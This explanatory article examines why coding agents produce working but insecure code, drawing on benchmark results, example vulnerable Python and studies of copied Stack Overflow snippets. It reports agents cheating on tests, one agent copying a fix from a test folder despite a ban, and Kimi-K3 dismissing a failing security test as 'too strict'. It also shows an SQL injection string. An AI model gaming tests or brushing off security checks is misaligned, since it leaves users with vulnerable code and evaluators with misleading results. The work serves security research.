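# Why pressure to finish the task leads coding agents to write insecure code

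## What an insecure shortcut is, and why ordinary tests miss it

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a software project through tools, over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The user describes a feature or a bug in ordinary language, and the agent changes the project's files until the work seems complete. The resulting code usually runs, but it often contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), even the strongest of six agents wrote code that was both working and secure for only a quarter of the tasks. Human programmers wrote insecure code long before agents existed, partly for the same reasons.

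### From request to finished change

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, instructions and checks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a command to list some files, or a final message to the user, which ends the turn. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

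Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request like "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

By default, the model decides for itself when to stop. Anthropic's *Best practices* says that "Claude stops when the work looks done" and advises users to supply a check that returns a pass or a fail, such as a test suite or a build. The agent then keeps working until the check passes. Users can also enforce this with a script that keeps the turn from ending until the check passes, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. This advice is sensible and lets people leave an agent unattended, but it also makes passing the check the working definition of "done". If the check covers only features, a pass gives the agent no reason to go back to an unsafe line.

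The same guide suggests using a second model as a reviewer. It tells users to have the reviewer flag only gaps in correctness or in the stated requirements, because a reviewer told to find gaps will report some even in sound work. Such a reviewer could easily fail to report a violation of a security requirement that nobody wrote down.

### Expected inputs and forbidden outcomes

A functional test is a program that checks whether code does what the user asked on expected inputs, while a security test is one that attacks the code, or inspects what it stores, to check for a given weakness.

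A functional test checks a few chosen inputs, such as whether the code returns the right order for a particular customer's name, while a security property must hold for every possible input, so that none makes the code reveal somebody else's order. Even ten thousand passing examples do not establish that. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a back door that grants full rights to any user who types "JoshuaCaleb". Testing could not find it, because nobody would think to try that string. A static analyser, which looks for flaws by reading code without running it, can at least in theory take all inputs into account.

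Thompson and Whittaker (2002) argued in *Testing for Software Security* that testers also miss such flaws because a security bug tends to be something extra that the software does, whereas an ordinary bug is usually a failure to do something it should. They imagined a media player that plays every file perfectly but leaves unencrypted copies on the disk. A tester who watches the playback sees nothing wrong. Wysopal (2003), in *Learning Security QA from the Vulnerability Researchers*, concluded that testers need "negative testing", which means feeding a program input that no normal user would send, such as a username of 50,000 characters.

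Security tests also run only a finite number of inputs, so a pass shows only that those particular attacks failed. Security tests alone can't show that a program is good, because a program that does nothing passes all of them, as Wu and colleagues point out. Evaluators therefore run ordinary tests as well.

Human programmers can easily write code that works but is insecure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 features that human programmers had first written with a vulnerability and later repaired. They kept a case only if the original code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests.

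### One order lookup, written twice

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a new endpoint, an address on the shop's server that other programs can call. It should take a customer's name, find that customer's order in the database, ask the payment service whether the order is paid, and return the answer. In the programming language Python, a safe version might look like this:

```python
def order_status(name):
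    order = db.execute(
        "SELECT id, item FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [name]
    ).fetchone()
    if order is None:
        return "no such order"
    reply = requests.get(
        PAYMENT_URL,
        params={"order": order["id"]},
        headers={"Authorization": os.environ["PAYMENT_KEY"]},
    )
    return {"item": order["item"], "paid": reply.json()["paid"]}
```

An unsafe version differs only in the database query and in the call to the payment service:

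```python
    order = db.execute(
        "SELECT id, item FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
    ).fetchone()
    ...
    reply = requests.get(
        PAYMENT_URL,
        params={"order": order["id"]},
        headers={"Authorization": "live_key_93bf"},
        verify=False,
    )
```

It has three flaws, each with an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's standard numbered list of software weakness types.

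The first is SQL injection, the subject of MITRE's *CWE-89*. SQL is a language for querying databases. The safe version sends the name separately from the query, which has a question mark where the name would go. The unsafe version puts the name directly into the query's text, so an attacker can choose a name that changes the query.

The second is a hard-coded secret, which is a password, key or token written directly into source code. According to MITRE's *CWE-798*, such code "will run successfully", but anyone with access to the code also has the secret. The safe version reads the secret from the server's settings instead.

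The third flaw is the setting `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checking. A certificate ties a cryptographic key to an identity, and the program checks it to confirm that the server is the payment service. Without this check, the program may connect to an impostor and trust what it sends back, as MITRE's *CWE-295* explains. Here the impostor could collect the payment key and report any order as paid.

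Two ordinary tests check the endpoint. In the first, searching for Ada Park, who bought and paid for a kettle, should return the kettle and "paid". In the second, searching for an unknown name should return "no such order". Both versions of the endpoint pass both tests.

If an attacker sends the name `x' OR 'a'='a`, the safe version looks for a customer with that name and finds none. In the unsafe version, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command, which now finds orders where the customer is x or where 'a' equals 'a'. The second condition is true of every row, so the endpoint returns the first order in the table even though the attacker hasn't named a customer. By varying the condition, the attacker can read the other orders one at a time. MITRE records that in 2008 attackers used a single string of this type to compromise a large number of web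 servers running many different programs.

That input exposes only the SQL flaw. Someone has to search the source code to find the key, and redirect the program's connection to a fake server to see whether the missing certificate check lets it through. Apple once shipped a similar flaw, known as "goto fail", in which one stray line of code skipped the certificate check. Functional tests would pass because the code worked with valid certificates, according to lecture slides on samsclass.info.

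Functional tests sometimes catch a security flaw by luck. If the shop's test data had included a customer named O'Reilly, a name MITRE uses in a related example, the apostrophe would have broken the unsafe query and the test would have failed. But the safe version can also fail a test that the unsafe one passes. This happens if the test machine has no payment key in its settings, or if the payment service's test server uses a self-signed certificate.

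The unsafe version is an insecure shortcut, an implementation that meets the visible requirement by leaving out, weakening or bypassing a protection. The term describes the code, not its author's intent. The "safe" version is safe only in these three respects. It doesn't check whether the caller is allowed to see the order, and the shop owner didn't ask for that check either.

Agents produce such shortcuts in real projects. In one example from *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older model, tried to repair code that built a system command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs.

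Wu and colleagues followed a more capable agent, running the model Kimi-K3, as it rebuilt a service that imports archives of settings files. The agent chose the default method for reading the files, which lets an uploaded file specify which program objects to create. It compiled the code, wrote 27 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and extended its checks to 33. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe reading method on the same task and passed both sets. Current models can therefore make the safe choice without losing functionality, but Kimi-K3's careful testing did not lead it to the safe method.

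Changing code to pass a test can even add a weakness. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), attacks on web-protocol programs written by one model, MiniMax-2.5, succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests and 42% of the time when its code passed all its functional tests. The paper attributes this to repairs that satisfy the tests but can introduce new vulnerabilities in the same part of the code. Because the result covers one model and one protocol, it suggests that the effect exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

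### Learning from test results, and cheating on them

Developers train many of the models behind coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as fixing a bug. A program then runs tests on the finished code and converts the result into a numerical reward, often 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats over many tasks. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the pass-all-tests reward "a standard recipe" for training such agents, and *SWE-RM* (2025) lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models trained with test feedback. If the reward depended only on the two ordinary tests above, both versions of the order lookup would score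 1.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The simplest form is cheating on the tests. An agent might edit the test file, or write an endpoint that returns "kettle, paid" whenever the name is Ada Park. Developers can penalise some of this directly. For example, the training scheme in *ExecCritic* (2026) gives zero reward to any attempt that makes a forbidden change to the tests. Agents can cheat on security tests too. Wu and colleagues found that many of the tests they inherited checked the text of the code instead of its behaviour, so a solution could sometimes pass by adding particular comments. They rewrote the tests so that each security test carries out an actual attack.

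Unlike code that cheats on the tests, an insecure shortcut gives the shop owner a working feature, but one with a security hole. The order lookup works for Ada Park and for customers who appear in no test. Hiding the tests or locking the test files would stop the cheating but not the shortcut. The shortcut also counts as reward hacking if the developers meant the reward to capture good software in general, but not if they meant it to capture only whether the feature works. In either case, evidence that a model tampers with tests is not by itself evidence that it writes unsafe queries.

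### Four explanations for the same code

A reviewer who finds the unsafe lookup cannot tell from the code alone how it came about. The author, human or model, may not have known it was unsafe, may have copied it from somewhere, or may have known of the danger and put the feature first. Training may also have made such code a habit. For a model, "knew" has to mean something researchers can observe, such as the same model writing the safe version or naming the flaw when asked.

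| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The author did not know | Even when asked for secure code, the author repeats the flaw | A general reminder is enough to remove the flaw |
| The author copied it | The code matches an earlier source, flaw included | The flaw appears where there was nothing similar to copy |
| The author knew but put the feature first | The author notes the risk and carries on, or removes a protection just after it causes an error | The author cannot identify the flaw when shown it |
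| Training made it a habit | The same model writes less secure code after training on test results than before | The model was equally insecure before that training |

These explanations overlap. A model may put the feature first because training rewarded that, and people often copy the very things they don't understand. One experiment will therefore rarely settle which explanation applies, though it can show that no single one covers everything.

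When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code to every task, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose by between 15 and 22 percentage points for three of the four models they retested. In many cases, the model could write the safe version but had not done so. Most solutions were still insecure. Wu and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, but a general reminder may also fail to direct a model to the specific danger in a task. *DualGauge* (2025), which audited 60 failed cases, found that the models were "not unaware" of security requirements but met only some of them, which suggests partial knowledge.

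Security experts who reviewed failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found different causes in different models. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had gaps in basic defences. Kimi-K3 left out whatever the specification did not spell out, and when its own tests revealed a security problem, it argued against fixing it ("the test is too strict"). This single study therefore provides one example in support of each of the first three explanations. For the fourth, the researchers only suggest that the general pattern could come from the field's focus on training agents to pass tests. They compared finished models with one another, but testing that suggestion would require comparing the same model before and after such training.

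## How often agents' working code is insecure

The figure of one task in four comes from the Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench), which Wu and colleagues released in October 2026. The figure's meaning depends on which tasks they chose and what they counted as insecure.

### From a fixed vulnerability to a task

A benchmark like this starts from a vulnerability that has already been found and fixed, because the code before and after the fix shows what unsafe and safe look like. Wu and colleagues took most of their vulnerabilities from CVE-Factory, a collection of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that researchers can reproduce. The collection held little Java, so five security experts built 100 more cases from flaws in their own companies' code. To favour hard cases, Wu and colleagues ranked the public vulnerabilities by the size of the project and the number of files and lines that the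 fix changed. They then drew from the top of the list for each language while making sure that every type of weakness appeared.

Next they wrote functional tests and security tests for each case. They kept a case only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both.

Then they made three tasks from each vulnerability by removing code for the agent to write. In the function task, the agent fills in the functions that the fix changed. In the file task, it rewrites whole files, and in the repository task, it rebuilds a larger part of the project, usually up to 8,000 lines. The team also deleted compiled copies, package caches and the project's version history, where an agent could have looked up the answer.

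The agent needs a specification of the missing code that doesn't reveal the fix. The model Qwen3.8-Max drafted each specification from the vulnerable code without seeing the fix. A separate agent, running the same model but shown the fix, rewrote any clause that revealed it or required the unsafe design. The experts then checked every clause.

One of the resulting tasks concerns a Java service that attaches storage drives by running the system's `mount` command. The specification gives the command and its arguments but not how the program should launch it. If the program joins the stored values into a single shell command, a path that ends in `; echo` and a word makes the shell run a second command. Passing the values as a list avoids this because no shell interprets them. Both versions mount drives correctly. Of the six models the team later tested, four used the list and two built the shell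 command.

In the final control runs, the reference fix had to pass both suites, and an agent that changed nothing had to fail both. The team also pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and dropped any security suite that this version passed, because such a suite still checked only the text of the code. Of 326 starting cases, 247 passed all the checks. The experts chose 150 of them, which makes 450 tasks in seven languages, covering 24 types of weakness.

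### What the six agents wrote

Each agent tried each task once, with no network access and a limit of 500 turns. The hidden tests ran afterwards in a separate container. The joint pass rate is the share of tasks where the code passes both the functional and security tests.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Joint, function tasks | Joint, repository tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 22.0% | 26.7% |
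| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 22.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 19.3% |

Dividing the joint rate by the functional rate gives the share of working code that is secure. This is 28% for Claude Fable 5, so 72% of its working solutions still had the vulnerability, as did 82% of Kimi-K3's. The ranking of the top two models means little, since Claude Fable 5 solved 113 tasks securely and GPT-5.6-Sol solved 111, with one attempt at each task. The models also succeeded on different tasks. Of the 450 tasks, 198 were solved securely by at least one model, but only 19 by all six.

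On larger tasks, the agents more often failed to produce a working feature, but their working code was no less secure overall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's joint rate fell from 22.7% to 16.0%, mostly because much more of its repository code didn't work, although Wu and colleagues describe the rate as flat or rising with scope for every model. A fairer comparison uses only the 52 vulnerabilities for which all six models wrote working code at every task size. On those, GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate rose from 23% on function tasks to 42% on repository tasks, while every other model's changed by less than eight points, some up and some down. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the unsafe design that the surrounding code leads to, whereas an agent that builds the module itself can choose its own checks.

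Taking more turns did little to make agents' code more secure. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns and solved the most tasks securely, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many turns and solved fewer securely. For most models, secure solutions took about as many turns as insecure ones. Agents seem to make the safe choice while writing the code, if they make it at all.

The type of weakness mattered far more. Across the six models, 34% of attempts were both working and secure when the danger was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list. The defence against these errors is a check right beside the code that needs it, which careful programmers write without being asked. The rate was close to zero when the defence was a policy that the specification never mentioned. Only three of 126 attempts prevented server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets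 a server to fetch something it should refuse to fetch. Only one of 144 prevented information exposure, in which a program reveals data it should withhold.

In one of the information exposure tasks, the agent had to write nine lines of configuration code, including a password field, for syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The project's other settings appear whenever syft prints its configuration. All six models followed that convention, so the password ended up in reports that syft's users publish. Claude Fable 5 checked that the values appeared in the report and described this as the expected result. The real fix keeps the same fields and changes the labels on two of them.

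### SusVibes, and agents that remember the fix

Zhao and colleagues built the 186 tasks in SusVibes in a similar way, but used the projects' own tests. They started with about 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes and kept those from Python projects in which the programmer also changed the tests. They used the tests added with each fix as the security tests, after reviewers revised any that accepted only one implementation. One agent deleted the feature from the old, vulnerable version of the project. Another wrote a request for it in the style of a GitHub issue, and a third checked that the request justified every line of the secure version. If it did not, the process started again with a larger deletion. The tasks cover 79 types of weakness, and the reference solutions change 175 lines on average.

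The researchers ran four models in three harnesses. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, a harness from academic research, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of working, secure code, at 12.9%, but got far fewer features working. Unlike the agents in the main LSCBench runs, these agents had received a general reminder about security. Even naming the exact type of weakness raised Claude's rate of working, secure code only to 15.1%.

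Some failures are subtle. For the web framework Django, Claude wrote a password check that returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version does a dummy calculation in that case so that every login attempt takes about the same time. Without that calculation, an attacker can time the responses to work out which usernames exist.

Newer agents score higher on SusVibes. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), written for the software security vendor Endor Labs, reports results for 21 combinations of model and harness. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Cursor, produced working code on 84.9% of tasks and code that was both working and secure on 24.0%. This is close to the best LSCBench result, and again 72% of the working code was insecure.

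Compagna first had to correct the scores, because some agents had recovered the published fix instead of working out their own. The prompt banned searching the web or the project's history, but in one task Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code found a fixed copy of the library in a test folder and copied the function character for character. More often, the models seemed to remember the fix from their training data. They reproduced long comments from the original patch word for word, and sometimes its vulnerability number, which appeared nowhere in the task. This kind of recall accounted for 137 of the 182 confirmed cases. After the re-evaluation, which also corrected some scoring errors, Claude Opus 4.8's joint rate in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

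Memory can also lower a score. On LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including its vulnerability. A benchmark made from public code therefore partly measures which version a model remembers. The 35 Java cases in LSCBench offer a rough check because they come from companies' own code, which a model is less likely to have seen. Claude Fable 5 had a joint rate of 34% on those cases, its best for any language, while the other five models scored between 10% and 18%. Its lead is therefore unlikely to come from remembering published fixes, although the Java cases also involve a different mix of weaknesses.

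### Whole backends and single functions

BaxBench (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 392 tasks, each of which is to write a small web server program from scratch. The graders then attack the running server with exploits written by security experts. In one group of tasks, the server converts ZIP archives, and the tests check whether an attacker can read a secret or overwrite files. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. That share is lower than on SusVibes or LSCBench, even though BaxBench tested older models.

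Veracode, a vendor of code scanners, runs a much simpler test, explained in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The test consists of 80 functions in four languages, each with a part missing and a comment describing what that part should do. The prompt doesn't mention security. Each function could contain one of four flaws: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (text from one user ends up in a web page as code) or log injection (a user can forge entries in a program's log). Veracode tests models without a harness and judges the results with its own static analyser.

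This method is easy to run and repeat, but it doesn't test whether the code does its job, only whether it compiles. The analyser also can't always determine whether a flaw matters. For example, a line that writes a variable to a log is dangerous only if the variable can contain text from outside, and a single function often doesn't show where its variables come from. Attacking the running program, as in LSCBench and BaxBench, gives much better evidence that a flaw is real, but it misses any flaw that nobody wrote an attack for.

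Veracode (2026) announced in October that the average pass rate had risen to 62%, from 56% in July, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, looked at the breakdown by flaw:

| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
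| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Vonk noticed that the October figures for individual flaws average only 50.4%, well short of the 62% headline figure, and changed too little to produce a six-point rise. Weighting can't easily explain the gap, because each flaw has the same number of tasks. More likely, the breakdown by flaw covers more models than the headline figure. In July, the 11 newest models averaged 56%, the same as the headline figure, while the averages by flaw came to 49% and seem to pool the more than 100 models Veracode has tested since 2025. If the October breakdown pools them too, a three-point rise for cross-site scripting would mean a much larger rise among the 18 newest models. But those are different models from July's, so the six-point rise doesn't show that any particular model family improved.

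### Why one evaluation gives 87% and another 25%

In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) compared Claude Code with their own system on the CWEval benchmark. Their system's joint pass rate was 92.1%, which was 6.2% higher than Claude Code's. That puts Claude Code at about 86% or 87%, depending on whether the 6.2% is in percentage points or a relative difference. On LSCBench, Claude Code's best result was 25.1%.

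Part of the gap comes from the instructions. In the CWEval comparison, Claude Code had a security-focused prompt. The best joint rate on LSCBench was only 46.2%, from GPT-5.6-Sol, even with the one-sentence security reminder. The evaluations also used different Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.

Most of the gap seems to come from the tasks, since CWEval's are much easier to solve securely. Al Mamun and Uddin also ran four open-weight models on CWEval with no special security help, and 29% of the models' working solutions were insecure. On LSCBench, the figure was at least 72% for every model, including the strongest.

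CWEval has 119 tasks whose solutions average about ten lines, while the reference code for LSCBench's function tasks averages 155 lines. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference in failure rates, because the agents' working code in LSCBench was no less secure on repository tasks that were many times longer. How the researchers selected the tasks probably matters more. Every task in LSCBench and SusVibes is based on a vulnerability that a human programmer once introduced. Suppose 100 programmers each write a file upload feature, and ten of them leave a vulnerability. A benchmark built from fixed vulnerabilities contains only those ten projects, and something about them, such as an unusual file format or a misleading library, may have made the mistake more likely. LSCBench then picks the harder cases among them. BaxBench did not select its tasks this way, and its failure rate of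 about half lies between the other two.

The LSCBench result applies to features where a serious security mistake is possible and at least one person has made it. It doesn't show that three quarters of all the features agents write have security holes, because many everyday requests, such as changing the colour of a button, offer little opportunity for one. The result is still relevant to a shop owner whose agent is writing a login page or a payment form.

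### How people do on the same tasks

It is much harder to say whether agents write less secure code than human programmers. On LSCBench and SusVibes, the original programmers all score zero because the benchmarks are built from tasks where they made security mistakes. An agent that secures a quarter of the tasks does better than their first attempts, but a second group of equally skilled programmers would also avoid some of those mistakes. To compare people with agents fairly, researchers would have to give new programmers the same specifications and run the same hidden tests on their code, which neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues did.

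Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023) came closer in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* They took places in C and C++ projects where a programmer had introduced a vulnerability, and had Copilot, an early AI programming assistant, continue the code from just before that point. Copilot wrote the same vulnerable code about a third of the time, the later fix about a quarter of the time, and something else in the remaining cases. So it did not simply repeat the human mistakes, but this study too included only places where a human had introduced a vulnerability.

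*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) compared people with and without an AI assistant on a set of security-related programming tasks. Among the 47 participants, those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that it was secure. The study is only weak evidence about agents working alone, because the assistant was far weaker than a current agent and people stayed in charge of the code. Users may well still be overconfident, though, since they now have even less reason to read the code once they see a working feature.

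### Whether newer models write safer code

In the first well-known study of the subject, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues found that about 40% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable in situations where a mistake was possible. The higher figure of 72% for Claude Fable 5 doesn't show that models have become worse, because the tasks were different. Pearce and colleagues used short completions, which they checked with a static analyser and by hand.

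The SusVibes results that Compagna published allow this for several Claude models in the same harness, Claude Code. The last column below is the joint rate divided by the functional rate.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
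| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |

The joint pass rate more than doubled. Up to Opus 4.6, it rose only because more of the code worked, while the secure share of working code stayed the same. Opus 4.7 raised that share, and Opus 4.8 did not raise it further. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet is a smaller type of model than Opus and Compagna did not re-evaluate Sonnet's result for cheating.

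The share of all requests that end in working but insecure code rose from 39% with Sonnet 4 to 59% with Opus 4.8. Users may care most about this share, which the table doesn't show directly. Sonnet 4 often failed to deliver a working feature, and broken features rarely go into use.

A separate study by Ilya Kabanov had similar results. The security vendor Checkmarx paid for the study but says it did not design the tests. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, Kabanov ran four recent models on 200 tasks from SusVibes and an older benchmark of short snippets. The models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but wrote code that was both working and secure for only 24% to 36%. In one of the tests, the model that produced the most working code came last on security.

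The average score on Veracode's tasks barely changed for a year before rising to 62%. The best score has changed even less, from the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini to 73% the following October. Veracode (2025) used an 80-task test, and one percentage point on a test of that size is less than one task. Veracode called the 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%, despite having reported the 72% a year earlier.

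Progress also varies by type of flaw. Models now usually write SQL queries safely in Veracode's short functions, and they may be getting better at preventing cross-site scripting, where modern web frameworks provide the safe method by default. For log injection, the share of secure code has stayed at around 12%. To prevent it, a model has to work out where a piece of text came from, and no standard function does that. SQL injection also remains a problem in larger projects. On the eight LSCBench cases that involve it, only 19% of attempts by the six agents were both working and secure.

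## Copying working code, from Stack Overflow to the agent's own repository

When six models added password settings to syft, they all copied how the project handled its other settings, and the password ended up in published reports. Programmers were copying unsafe code long before this. Many took it from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, often with code that is ready to paste. Two studies of Android apps examined how secure such code is and how far it spreads.

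### Android programmers and their sources

*You Get Where You're Looking for* (Yasemin Acar and colleagues, 2016) combined a survey of 295 Android developers with a laboratory experiment on 54 people. Most of the surveyed developers who had looked up certificates or encryption said they had done it much as they would for any other programming problem. Search engines and Stack Overflow were popular sources for both. Acar, Backes and colleagues retold the results in a 2017 magazine article.

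The participants in the experiment, 89% of them students, had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks in a small app that tracked where its user spent the day. They had to make the app connect securely to a server whose certificate had the wrong name, let other apps by the same developer use one of its services, save the user's login and password on the phone, and make a button call customer support. Each task had at least one safe solution and one unsafe solution that also worked. For example, the password could go into storage that only this app could read or storage open to every app on the phone. The instructions did not ask for security.

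One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only two books, and the fourth any source. The researchers had checked beforehand that each source contained a secure solution to every task.

| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) | 10 |
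| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 |

The Stack Overflow group got 67% of its tasks working, compared with 40% for the documentation group. But the two groups were about the same size and produced the same number of solutions that were both working and secure, so the Stack Overflow group's lead came entirely from insecure code. The book group did best at producing code that was both working and secure, though only one person in the free-choice group opened a book.

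Participants who could choose their own sources often began with the official documentation, then turned to a Stack Overflow snippet as the time limit approached. Their results resembled those of the Stack Overflow group. This suggests that time pressure played a part, but every group had the same limit, so the researchers did not test its effect directly.

Participants wrote insecure code partly because the code they found was often insecure. They opened 41 relevant discussions on Stack Overflow, of which 20 contained ready-to-use code, and ten of those contained only insecure code. Only three of these ten mentioned the security implications. Some participants recognized the danger anyway, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" and still used the snippet. The 14 professionals completed more of the four tasks than the other participants (2.8 on average, against 2.1), but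 about the same share of their working solutions was secure.

### Why pasted code passes the copier's test

In the task with the wrong certificate, the app stops with an error because the name on the certificate doesn't match the server's address. The programmer searches for the error message, finds a few lines that accept any certificate, pastes them in and runs the app again. The error is gone and the data arrives, so the problem looks solved. In effect, the programmer has run one functional test, with the genuine server, and hasn't checked whether the app would reject an impostor. One safe solution is to insist on a correct certificate, but it fails the programmer's test because the app can't connect until somebody replaces the wrong one.

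Votes on Stack Overflow do little to distinguish secure code from insecure code. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, found that insecure answers had an average score of 4.4 and secure ones 4.8. They suggest that voters may mostly reward code that works. Insecure snippets with a security warning in the comments even appeared in more apps than those without one, probably because widely read snippets attract both more warnings and more copying.

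### Tracing snippets into 1.3 million apps

To measure how far unsafe snippets spread, Fischer and colleagues searched all the Android discussions on Stack Overflow up to March 2016 for code that used certain security libraries, and found about 4,000 snippets. Reviewers labelled the 1,360 distinct snippets that came from answers, calling a snippet insecure only if the flaw was obvious, such as a fixed encryption key or a disabled certificate check. The researchers then trained a classifier on the words and symbols in these labelled snippets. In its best trial, it agreed with the reviewers 90% of the time. It marked 1,161 of the 3,834 distinct snippets as insecure.

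Next, they looked for the snippets in 1,305,820 free apps from Google's app store. Apps are distributed as compiled code, without the source code, so the researchers converted apps and snippets into a common form and compared how data flowed through each function. They counted a match only if the structure was very similar and the app's code contained all of the snippet's constants and calls to security libraries. This method could detect a copy with renamed variables but would miss one in which the snippet's encryption key had been changed.

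Security-related snippets appeared in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. The affected apps included 4,243 finance apps.

A single snippet accounts for most of this. It appeared in 180,388 apps and replaces Android's certificate checker with one whose methods are empty, so it accepts every certificate. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4%. The empty checker is also the weakest evidence of copying. It contains no instructions to compare, so the researchers matched it by its method names, which are fixed by the Java standard library. Any programmer who switched off certificate checking this way would have produced a match, even without using Stack Overflow. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully prove where the snippets came from. Their count shows that unsafe code posted on Stack Overflow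 was also very common in real apps. The evidence that people paste such code comes from Acar and colleagues, who watched them do it.

### One task, two versions of the surrounding code

A coding agent has less need to search the web for snippets because it already has a whole project to read. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether flaws in that project carry over into the agent's new code in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). They gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the nearby code.

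In 96 of the tasks, the agent wrote a new backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. These tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The project also contained up to five finished applications, which the new one didn't need and the prompt didn't mention. The researchers had prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application, and both versions passed all the functional tests. They then ran functional tests and real attacks on the agent's code.

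The three agents ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. Their joint pass rate averaged 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours than with none, and 4.4 points higher with secure neighbours. These effects are small. Each agent made 288 attempts under each condition, so Claude Opus 5's 2.1-point loss amounts to six attempts and could easily be chance. The results are more convincing taken together, because all three agents' rates moved in the same direction. In a further test, the prompt told agents to follow the neighbours' style, and both the harm and the benefit grew as the number of neighbours rose from one to five.

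When the neighbouring code contained only types of weakness that did not apply to the new application, the results changed little and in no consistent direction. So the agents were reproducing particular mistakes rather than becoming careless in general.

The other 20 tasks come from five widely used projects written in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg. Each is based on a known memory error. The researchers removed the faulty code, described what it should do without mentioning the danger, and looked for code elsewhere in the project that did a similar job. They then made two copies of the project, one with the necessary safety check in the similar code and one without it. The agent succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original error did not crash it.

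Five agents tried each task five times. Their success rates were 25 to 49 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe, with an average drop of 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%.

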